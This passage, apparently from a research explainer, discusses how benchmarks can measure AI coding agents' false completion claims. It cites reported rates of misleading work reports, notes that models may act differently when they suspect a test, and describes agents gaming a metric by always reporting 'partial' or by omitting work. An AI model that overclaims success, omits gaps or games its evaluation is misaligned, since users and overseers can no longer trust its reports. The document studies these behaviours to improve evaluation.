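AI companies publish system cards, which describe how a new model performed in their own safety and capability tests. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and for Claude Sonnet 5 include scores for "false completion claims". In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

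These measures are a sign that developers consider false reporting worth tracking, but they can't replace a benchmark's own count because each company chooses its tests and denominators. A rate per coding session may differ widely from a rate per failed task for the same model. To compare companies, a reader would need the number of runs, verified failures and completion claims behind each figure, ideally on the same public tasks.

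Independent tests also show whether a reported remedy works elsewhere. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. Smyth and colleagues found that the later GPT-5.6 models explicitly claimed a complete review in 48.4% of the reviews they left incomplete. Including reports that didn't disclose gaps, 93.6% of the models' reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. One possible explanation is that training on impossible tasks teaches a model to report a task as "infeasible", but not to report its work as "partial" when it has skipped some files. A benchmark that records both statuses could test this.

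### Does asking for a status change what agents do?

Requiring an agent to choose between "complete" and "partial" may change its behavior. The agent might recheck its work, or pick "complete" where it would otherwise have stopped without comment. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to describe the scope of their reviews but avoided questioning them after the run, because models may behave differently when they suspect a test. VIGIL's experiment with a more neutral prompt mostly measured task scores, so it doesn't settle whether the prompt affects false claims.

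Benchmark designers can measure the effect of requesting a status by leaving the request out of a random half of the runs, then having people label the final messages without knowing which half each came from. If the success rates and labels are similar in both halves, the request has had little effect. If agents make fewer false claims when asked for a status, the benchmark should publish the false claim rates for both halves, and a company that wants the lower rate should include the same request in its product.

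The order of the questions can also help. If the agent writes its message to the user before it learns of the status, the status can't influence the message. This works only if the earlier instructions don't mention the status, and an agent that has seen the benchmark in training may expect it anyway.

### What logging costs

The minimum record adds little to the cost of an experiment. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on about 318,000 runs, or roughly a dollar per run. If the three fields took 100 bytes per run, they would add about 32 megabytes across the experiment. The agent's status would add a few words of output to each run.

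The optional fields vary more in the resources they require. Saving final states takes storage, and grading intermediate states means running the verifier many times. Some tests take hours or need special hardware. A benchmark can save the states for all runs and grade only a random sample, as long as the sample includes both passes and failures.

Sediqin and colleagues' audit suggests starting with repeated grading, since it requires no new agent runs. This check alone confirmed 156 of 180 published passes on Terminal-Bench and 50 of 84 on Agents' Last Exam. The unconfirmed passes include some that the researchers couldn't grade again, so they aren't all errors. Running each task five times costs much more and instead tests whether the agent would succeed again.

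Leaving false claims undetected takes up users' time. In the cases that *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* could trace, dealing with a challenged report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were 3 messages and 5.6 minutes. These figures exclude users' reading and thinking time and cover only problems that users noticed.

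### An agent that never claims success

If a leaderboard ranked agents by how few false completion claims they made, a developer could win by having the agent report "partial" after every run, since it would never claim completion. But users would have to check every booking, including the completed ones.

To prevent this, a benchmark can publish the share of passed runs that the agent reported as complete next to the share of failed runs that it reported as complete. In the notation used earlier, the difference between them is

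$$J = \frac{a}{s} - \frac{f}{1-s}$$

Statisticians call this measure Youden's index and use it to judge medical tests. It equals 1 if the agent reports "complete" after every success and never after a failure. It equals 0 if the agent is as likely to report "complete" after a failure as after a success.

| | Passes reported complete | Failures reported complete | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 1 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 0.75 |
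| Release 2 | 65 of 65 | 35 of 35 | 0 |
| Release 2, changed to report "partial" every time | 0 of 65 | 0 of 35 | 0 |

Changing release 2 to report "partial" every time removes all 35 false completion claims but leaves $J$ at zero, because the status still doesn't depend on whether the booking succeeded. The supplier can raise $J$ only by making the status depend more closely on the outcome. However, $J$ shouldn't replace the counts, because it doesn't account for how much harm a false claim does.

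An agent could still report "partial" and write a confident message to the customer, so the benchmark has to compare the reported status with the message. It also has to check for omissions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* warns that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out. In one case, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but for one of them it had only made preparations. Withdrawing the whole statement would remove the error but also hide the work the agent had done. A good report would list the places it had updated and say that the remaining button still needed its tooltip.
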